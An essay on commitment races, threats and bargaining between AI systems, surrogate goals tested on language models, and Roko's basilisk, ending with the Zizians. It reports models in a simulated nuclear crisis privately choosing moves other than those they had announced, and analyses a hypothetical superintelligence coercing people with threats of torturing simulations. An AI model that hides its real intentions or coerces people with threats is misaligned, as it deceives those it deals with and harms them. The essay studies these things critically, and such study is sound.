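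Predicting more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem. To work out what Bob will do, Alice may have to work out what Bob expects of her, which depends on what she expects of Bob, and so on. Either of them can stop this regress by committing to a policy and leaving the other to respond. If both do so, Alice offends, Bob punishes her, and the total is −135, the worst result in the table.

Knowing more can weaken an agent's position, because an agent that learns of another's commitment may have to yield to it. This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much about whom they will meet or what would be fair. Kokotajlo responds to the objection that intelligent machines would never be so foolish by arguing that they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger.

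The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to check what the other has done. Both may bind their successors during that delay, and the demands then add up to 120 per cent.

It is unclear whether a general solution exists. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Within days its author added that this argument might have a fatal flaw, but still claimed that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

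*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when neither side will back down. In its experiment, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then privately chose its actual move. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced between 72 and 75 per cent of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only half the time. Claude was reliable when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced.

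The models could also choose among eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never chose any. Their opponents threatened them anyway, and every game included nuclear threats or posturing from at least one side. The models hadn't bound themselves to refuse, so an opponent could still hope they would give in. Every game also ended with a winner, which made conceding look like losing, whereas real leaders can often concede something and still avoid a worse result.

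### Telling threats from offers

An agent that refused every conditional proposal could never trade, so the usual advice is to refuse threats and accept offers. Telling them apart requires a baseline, meaning what would happen to the target without the proposal. A baker who says "pay me or you get no bread" is making an offer, because a customer who declines is no worse off than if the baker had said nothing. The blackmailer is making a threat, because a victim who refuses is worse off than if the blackmailer had never started her program.

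The choice of baseline is often disputable. For example, a driver might agree to rescue a traveller from the desert only for 1,000 dollars. If the baseline is that the driver passes without stopping, this is an offer. But if drivers have a duty to rescue people for free, the driver is threatening to withhold help the traveller is entitled to. A traveller who accepts this moral baseline and refuses all threats will refuse to pay and die in the desert.

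A better baseline than what would happen next is what the proposer would do if it expected that no one would ever pay. Suppose a gang breaks a shop's windows every week and then proposes to stop for a fee. Compared with next week's broken windows, this is an offer. But if the gang would leave the windows alone if it expected no shop ever to pay, it is making a threat, and a known policy of refusing gives it no reason to continue. This baseline is close to Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, and it identifies the proposals that refusing can discourage. However, the shopkeeper has to know the gang's motives, which the gang can disguise. It could even recruit people who enjoy breaking windows, so that the damage would continue whether or not anyone paid. The shopkeeper would then have to ask whether the gang would have recruited them if it had never expected a payment.

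By this test, the punisher in the running example is making a threat, because a utilitarian punisher would spare a target known to refuse. Yet the target is about to gain 10 by imposing a loss of 100 on other people. If people are entitled to be left alone, the target is the aggressor and the punisher is only trying to protect the baseline. Someone who refuses all threats will also refuse defensive ones. To refuse only the non-defensive ones, they need a view about who is entitled to what, and the other side may not share it.

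Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist and heavily punish bullying, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

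A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two systems have to divide 100 units of a resource, and get nothing if they don't agree. System A can use all of it, while system B has no use for more than 50. If B receives $t$ units, where $t$ is at most 50, the product of their gains is $(100-t)t$. This is greatest when $t$ is 50, so the Nash solution gives each of them 50. The most that A could gain is 100 and the most that B could gain is 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires

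$$\frac{100-t}{100}=\frac{t}{50}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=33\tfrac13.$$

B thinks it is entitled to 50, and A thinks it is entitled to about 67. Together they demand about 17 more than is available, and each sees the other as a bully. Both solutions also take as given a baseline, which is what each side would get without an agreement. A side that can credibly threaten to make the other worse off can change that baseline, so neither solution settles which baseline to use.

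### Giving threats a harmless target

Another approach accepts that threats will sometimes happen and sometimes fail, and tries to make the failures less harmful. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests adding a "meaningless" goal to an agent's existing ones, in the hope that anyone making threats will target that goal instead. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it a surrogate goal the following year.

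Suppose the target in the running example sends an AI agent to act on their behalf, and has built it to care about stopping the punisher from burning banknotes. The punisher can threaten to burn notes worth 5 units, which is what the punisher would have lost by carrying out the original punishment. The agent minds this as much as it would mind the target losing 40, so the same chance that the punisher will follow through deters it. But if the threat fails and the punisher carries it out, the target loses nothing, so the total is −95 instead of −135, provided the agent itself doesn't suffer when the notes burn.

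This achieves what Bentham wanted from hanging a man in effigy, without deceiving anyone. An effigy frightens only people who mistake it for a man, while the agent minds the burning even though it knows that its owner won't be hurt. This also helps a utilitarian who chooses policies, because carrying out the punishment now destroys only 5 units. A policy of punishing is therefore worthwhile if the target has more than about a 5 per cent chance of reading it correctly, rather than a one-in-three chance. But after an isolated offence, an act-utilitarian still has no reason to burn the notes.

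The Center on Long-Term Risk treats surrogate goals as an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The two sides don't have to agree on a baseline or a fair division. The target's agent gives in exactly as often as before, so the punisher loses no bargaining power.

The punisher must believe that the agent really minds the burning, and must have a reason to threaten that instead of the target. If the agent minds both equally, the punisher has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The agent could provide one by minding the burning slightly more, or by giving in slightly less often to threats against the target. But Baumann observes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that such fine adjustments are hard to make when each side has private information, because neither may know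 how attractive the two threats are to the other.

The arrangement may also encourage recklessness. A target who loses nothing if the punishment is carried out would like the agent to offend, and a punisher who expects the target to interfere has no reason to accept the substitute. The target can avoid this by first giving the agent its new goal and then letting the agent, which does mind the threatened loss, decide what to concede. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, people who want to use them will have to act early.

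### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a threat that should matter to nobody, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

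The team first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, so they would have passed the test without adopting any new goal. Others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team changed the instructions to make the responses more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. They then compared four methods:

1. explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt,
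2. training the model on examples of the desired responses,
3. using three separate prompts, so that the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original, and
4. using the same three prompts after training a model to do the translation.

The team judged each method by how closely a model's chance of giving in to the money-burning threat matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. Training the model worked best, the three-prompt method came a close second, and a simple explanation did much worse. The team could train only GPT-3.5, using 69 of the scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-prompt method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

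A surrogate goal could do harm if the agent pursued it when nobody was making a threat, for instance by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The team therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but faced no threat. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model. A simple explanation changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 if it didn't. The three-prompt method also had little or no effect on scores on general tests of ability. Oesterheld and colleagues favour it overall because it has the fewest side effects.

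The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. A more basic limitation is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make. The models learned to respond to both threats in much the same way, but someone making threats might still prefer the harmful one. The agents also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real restaurant owner could answer a smear campaign with advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be to a company that burns its own money.

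## Roko's argument about a future machine that punishes simulations

Roko's machine is in the same position as Bob, because the people it might punish make their choices before it exists. But these people can't read its code as Alice could, and they may be dead by the time it could punish anyone.

Roko posted his argument on 23 July 2010. He was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation behind LessWrong. The day before, he had written about donors who wanted to give the institute everything they could without feeling guilty about neglecting their families. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki that is critical of LessWrong, quotes the new post at some length. The argument goes roughly like this:

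1. If all goes well, people will one day build a superintelligent machine that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This was Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.
2. The sooner this happens the better, since about 150,000 people die every day and the machine could save many of them.
3. People who know about the dangers to humanity's survival can make this outcome more likely by giving money.
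4. Some of them would give more if they expected the machine to punish anyone who had known and held something back.
5. The machine reasons as a functional or updateless Bob would, so it treats its policy as something that these people can foresee.
6. It will therefore adopt a policy of punishing them if the extra donations do more good than the punishments do harm.

The machine would not punish people who had ignored the danger. It would punish people who were already donating but gave less than all their disposable income, or, Roko suggested, perhaps only the less generous half of them. Thinking about the argument would make a person's position worse, because the policy can only influence people who have thought about it. As a way out, Roko proposed buying a lottery ticket with a firm resolve to donate any winnings. He reasoned that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics,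 some version of the buyer would win and pay for the research.

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger explains that Roko was arguing against building the machine and did not want anyone to obey it. Another user had objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not more money. Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob, and that the institute should switch to a design that couldn't punish people who were trying to reduce the risks. Bensinger found that the websites repeating the popular version, in which the argument is a way to frighten people into donating, never cited a case of anyone using it that way.

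Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian". Yudkowsky argued that a machine acting on human values would not carry it out, because torture and blackmail are contrary to those values. He put the probability at about zero, and said that if he ever expected a design to behave this way, he would build a different one.

The two claims are compatible. Most people think it is wrong to torture someone for giving away only half their income, and a machine designed to act on what people value would presumably take that into account. If so, Roko's argument fails against the design he was criticising. But a machine designed only to maximise total welfare would not rule out the torture on those grounds. Whether it punished people would depend on whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

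### The utilitarian sum

Suppose that people will build the machine sooner or later anyway, and that building it early is worth $V$. Let $q$ be the amount by which the machine's true policy of punishing raises the chance of this. Let $n$ be the number of copies it then punishes, each of which suffers a loss of $S$. Judged in advance, the policy is worth having only if

$$qV > nS.$$

At 150,000 deaths a day, building the machine a year early would save about 55 million lives, if it could prevent every death. If $q$ is one in a million, $qV$ is about 55 lives. A machine that punishes 1,000 copies can then justify the policy only if each of them suffers less than the equivalent of losing about a twentieth of a life. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the limit rises to about 55 lives' worth of suffering each, which leaves room for a great deal of torture. So Roko had a point about utilitarianism,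 since a large enough $V$ can justify almost anything even when $q$ is small. (If people may never build the machine at all, $nS$ should be multiplied by the chance that they do, which makes the policy easier to justify.)

Once the machine exists, $V$ is secure. The machine then chooses between $V$ and $V-nS$, so an act-utilitarian machine spares everyone, however large $V$ is. A machine that chooses policies as functional decision theory recommends would still punish, provided that $q$ actually depends on its policy and is large enough.

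Such a machine would have a better case for punishing than the punisher in the running example, who has only one target and has failed to deter them. If the threat persuaded some donors to give more and the machine exists earlier because of them, its policy has already done some good. Gauthier's later theory might then allow it to punish the donors who held back, just as it allows the punishment of the twentieth target after the other nineteen have refrained. Parfit's objection still applies, because the machine would keep everything it had gained even if it did not punish them.

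Doubt makes the policy harder to justify. If $G$ is how bad giving everything would be for a donor, the threat works on a self-interested donor only if $pS>G$. Roko later wrote that the chance of harm he had in mind was something like one in 500. For a donor who accepts that figure, the punishment has to be more than 500 times as bad as giving up all their disposable income. The punishment must be worse when people believe the argument less, and a utilitarian machine has to count all of it in $nS$.

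The value of $q$ could also be negative. Roko responded to the threat by opposing the machine, and Yudkowsky said he would have built another one. If the people best at foreseeing the policy react like this, the policy makes the machine less likely to exist. A utilitarian machine would then have reason to reject it even without counting the suffering.

### Whether anyone can foresee the machine's policy

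$q$ includes only the effect of the machine's true policy. If frightened readers would have donated just as much to a machine that was going to spare them, $q$ is zero no matter how much they donate. As with the rumour about the punisher in the running example, the machine would then do best if people believed the threat but it punished nobody.

Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get into Alice's position even by trying. RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human.

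Some LessWrong users have replied more recently that a rough model may be enough. People who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. Likewise, most of what goes on in a superintelligent mind may not affect whether it would punish anyone, and the part that does may be simple enough to explain in a blog post. If so, a person who works through the argument today and a machine that works through it later are doing the same short piece of reasoning.

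This is a good reply to the comparison with ants, but it doesn't make $q$ positive. The reasoning that a person can follow explains why the machine would benefit if people expected punishment. A machine that would punish people and one that only wants them to expect punishment would both accept this reasoning. To respond to the machine's true policy, a reader would have to tell the two machines apart, and the short argument doesn't help with that. One defender answers that if the machine could soundly reject the case for punishing, people must have been mistaken to find it convincing. That inference seems right, but people may in fact be mistaken.

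Defenders also point out that a machine with enormous resources would need very few of them to punish people. One suggests that the machine could use even fewer by punishing people only in those possible universes that have some rare, randomly distributed property. But if the machine gains nothing from actually punishing people, using even a few resources is a reason not to do it.

Yudkowsky's point about human values has less force against versions of the argument that don't assume the machine is benevolent. In these, the punisher is any superintelligence whose goal is better served the more likely it is to exist. It gives no weight to the suffering it causes, so it compares $qV$ only with the resources the punishment would use, and $V$ is now the value of its existence to itself. This removes the utilitarian limit on how bad the punishment can be. But the machine still needs a positive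 $q$, and it has the same reason as before to prefer a bluff. Giving in would also be much worse for everyone else, since it would help create a machine willing to torture people whenever that was useful.

The builders could let people foresee the policy by writing it into the machine and publishing the code. The threat would then come from living people who had announced it, and others could try to stop them.

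### Harm to a copy

If the machine arrives during the target's lifetime, it can punish the target in person. Otherwise it has to punish a copy, and it is unclear why the target should fear that.

The usual answer is that the copy would be the same person as the target. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post that ridicules the argument, gives the reasoning that a perfect copy of someone's mind would essentially be that person, so making one amounts to bringing them back to life. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky holds a similar view, that a mind is a pattern of information and a person should regard another instance of the pattern as themselves, not as a very similar twin. Someone who thinks that a person is a particular living body, or needs an unbroken history, will regard the copy as somebody else with their memories.

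Even if the pattern view is correct, the machine would have to reproduce the pattern accurately. It would have emails, photographs and forum posts, but most of what a dead person thought and remembered left no record. According to RationalWiki's article, recovering it would require reversing entropy. A copy made from what survives, with the gaps filled by guesswork, might resemble the target about as well as a character in a good biographical novel. The pattern view leaves open whether that is close enough to count as the target.

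The same article concludes that the argument becomes meaningless if the copy isn't you, because you won't feel its pain, but this is true only for purely self-interested people. An altruist would want to prevent the torture of a thousand strangers, so the machine could threaten an altruist with harm to anyone, without reconstructing the dead. But if the machine's arrival would be good, an altruist who cares about everybody's welfare already has a reason to make it arrive early. The copies matter mainly for donors who keep money back for themselves, which is the group Roko described.

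Doubts about identity weaken the threat without reducing the harm. Suppose a target gives a copy's pain one tenth of the weight of their own, either because they are unsure that it would be theirs or because the likeness is poor. The condition for deterrence becomes

$$p\times 0.1\times S > G,$$

so the punishment has to be ten times as severe as it would be for the target in person. The copy feels all of it, whoever the copy is, and a utilitarian machine must count it in full.

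### Whether the target might already be a copy

A related argument avoids the question of identity. In February 2010, some months before Roko's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described a machine that threatens to run many simulations of a person and torture them if the real person doesn't do as it asks. The person can't tell whether they are real or a simulation about to suffer. Roko didn't use this argument, but people often combine it with his.

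If the machine runs $N$ simulations of the target making the choice, and each is indistinguishable from the original, the target might reasonably put the chance of being a simulation at

$$\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

If the machine runs nine simulations of a person making the choice, someone who seems to be that person has a 90 per cent chance of being simulated. The punishment then falls on the same person who made the choice, so the threat does not require anyone to care about a copy in the distant future.

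The possibility that the target is a simulation makes the threat more frightening, but only if the target already expects the machine to run simulations. A machine that only needs people to believe its threat doesn't have to run any. It also doesn't need simulations to find out what people did, because their choices will be part of history by the time it exists. So the target's chance of being a simulation can't be high unless the machine has some other reason to run them, and whether it has one is in doubt.

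For a utilitarian machine, the extra simulations are also hard to justify. Going from nine simulations to 99 raises the target's chance of being a simulation only from 90 to 99 per cent, but multiplies the number of victims by eleven.

RationalWiki applies the same doubt to the machine. It can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation, run by something more powerful to find out whether it would torture people. That might make it hesitate. But the beings running the test might just as easily want it to be ruthless, and the machine may have no way of knowing which is more likely.

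### Rival machines and Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God. As The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* summarises his argument, a mistaken believer loses very little, while a mistaken unbeliever goes to hell. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examines what Roko's argument owes to older religious arguments of this kind. She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of implicit religion in a community that prides itself on not being religious.

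The standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might send people to hell for believing out of prudence. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that a machine might similarly punish people who helped to build its rival. In 2020 Roko himself compared his argument to Pascal's and said it was open to the same objection.

The two arguments differ in one important respect. Pascal's stakes are infinite, so any chance of hell, however small, outweighs every finite cost, and two gods with opposite demands leave no sensible way to do the sum. Roko's machine threatens a very large but finite punishment, so the opposing risks can be subtracted. Let $p_A$ be the chance that a machine will punish a person for not helping, and $p_B$ the chance that one will punish them equally severely for helping. Giving everything is then worthwhile for a self-interested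 person only if

$$(p_A - p_B)\,S > G.$$

The risks cancel exactly only if they are equal, and defenders of the argument deny that they are. They reply that many people have had the obvious idea of a machine that wants people to help create it, while a machine that punishes people for helping has to be invented to make a point. That is a fair reply, but the difference in probability also has to be large enough. If the punishment is 500 times as bad as giving everything, $p_A$ has to exceed $p_B$ by more than one in 500. A person who puts $p_A$ at three in a thousand and $p_B$ at half that should keep their money. A worse punishment lowers this threshold, but a utilitarian machine can't make the punishment worse than the limit set by $qV$.

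People would also struggle to know which actions would please which machine, because a donation to one laboratory may delay another. The science fiction writer Charles Stross adds that if a superintelligence develops by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people alive today will have at most a very indirect part in creating it. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendants.

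Defenders of the argument have suggested that the possible machines might cooperate instead of cancelling each other out, since all of them would benefit if people were easy to threaten. But many of them would have incompatible goals, and helping one into existence usually makes the others less likely. In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky suggested that a benevolent machine might undo whatever other machines gained by blackmail, so that nobody would have a motive to try it.

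### Whether anyone has refuted the argument

In several recent LessWrong posts and comments, people complain that the site's users agree that Roko's argument fails but disagree about why. Some users reject the decision theory. Others rely on the difficulty of modelling the machine, rival machines or a policy of refusing all threats. Each objection has a reply, and none is a proof. The people complaining add that someone who still sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of extreme torture can't be expected to dismiss it.

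The complaint is partly right. According to LessWrong's own article on the subject, nobody has yet formally solved the problem of blackmail or fully stated updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky has said he knows of further obstacles to the argument, but he won't describe them in case somebody finds a way round them, so they can't reassure anyone who doesn't already trust him.

Critics also tend to exaggerate how improbable a chain of assumptions is. RationalWiki's article lists about ten things that must all be true for the threat to work, and calls the probability too tiny to think about. But if an argument has five independent steps, each with a 0.3 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about one in 400, which is small but larger than some risks people take precautions against.

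Still, the threat works only if every step holds, so it doesn't matter if critics disagree about which one fails. The step about the machine's true policy also seems much weaker than the others, because no one has explained how a person today could respond differently to a sincere machine and a bluffing one. The complaint also leaves out the risk of being treated just as badly for obeying. A one-in-a-thousand chance of torture for refusing is no reason to obey unless that other risk is smaller by a large enough margin.

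Some defenders reply that sufficiently painful torture outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. But a person who accepted this would have to hand over their wallet to any stranger who threatened something horrible enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

One LessWrong commenter has proposed that defenders of Roko's argument try to write a simple program that maximises its expected utility and concludes, from explicit premises, that a future machine is blackmailing it. This would be a useful test because anyone could inspect each step, and the defenders would have to specify what the program knows about the blackmailer, which is where the verbal argument is vaguest.

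### What belief in the argument did to people

Roko reported in 2010 that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. This report is the original evidence for the best-known claim about the argument, and later accounts have enlarged it. A 2014 article in the magazine Slate mentioned nightmares and near-breakdowns among several LessWrong users. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, attributes Roko's sentence about the nightmares to Yudkowsky, who had only quoted it before replying.

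In the notice that replaced Roko's post, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He didn't say how many readers were affected or what had happened to them. Roko's distress is better documented because he described it himself. A few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas or come across the link that first led him to them.

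The only figures come from a 2016 survey that asked past and present LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of 1,606 respondents, 79.4 per cent said no, 8.8 per cent said yes, and 11.8 per cent said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents had chosen to take part, so the percentages may not be typical. They suggest that the fear was real but affected a minority. Because the question asked about "any sort of anxiety", the answers don't show how severe the anxiety was or how long it lasted.

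Many people took Yudkowsky's reaction as proof that he believed the argument. His first reply encouraged this reading, since he wrote in capital letters that thinking about such machines in enough detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. He later explained that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. Bensinger reports that other users also promptly rejected the argument. RationalWiki's article describes some commenters who were convinced that reading the post had put them in danger, but also mentions extensive refutations in the same discussion.

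The ban lasted a little over five years, until October 2015. It seems to have made things worse for the people it was supposed to protect. The moderators deleted whole discussions, which consisted largely of counterarguments, so worried readers couldn't find the rebuttals. Some of these readers asked RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote an article partly in response. One user tried to end the ban by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time he saw the moderators censor a post, for example by emailing bloggers who might help to get a harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky did not give in.

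The most serious documented case is that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger whose followers are known to outsiders as Zizians. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted from her blog. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of all the unfriendly machines would torture her until the end of the universe. Roko had described almost the reverse, a machine that would punish people for doing too little to save the world. The two started from similar ideas but arrived at opposite demands, as one would expect from the many-gods objection.

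Investigators have linked members of the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of a California landlord and a United States border agent. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail awaiting trial, and described their apparent beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence as radical. According to Moise's *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (2026), prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. The blog is good evidence of what LaSota feared, but nobody has produced evidence that this fear led to any of the deaths.
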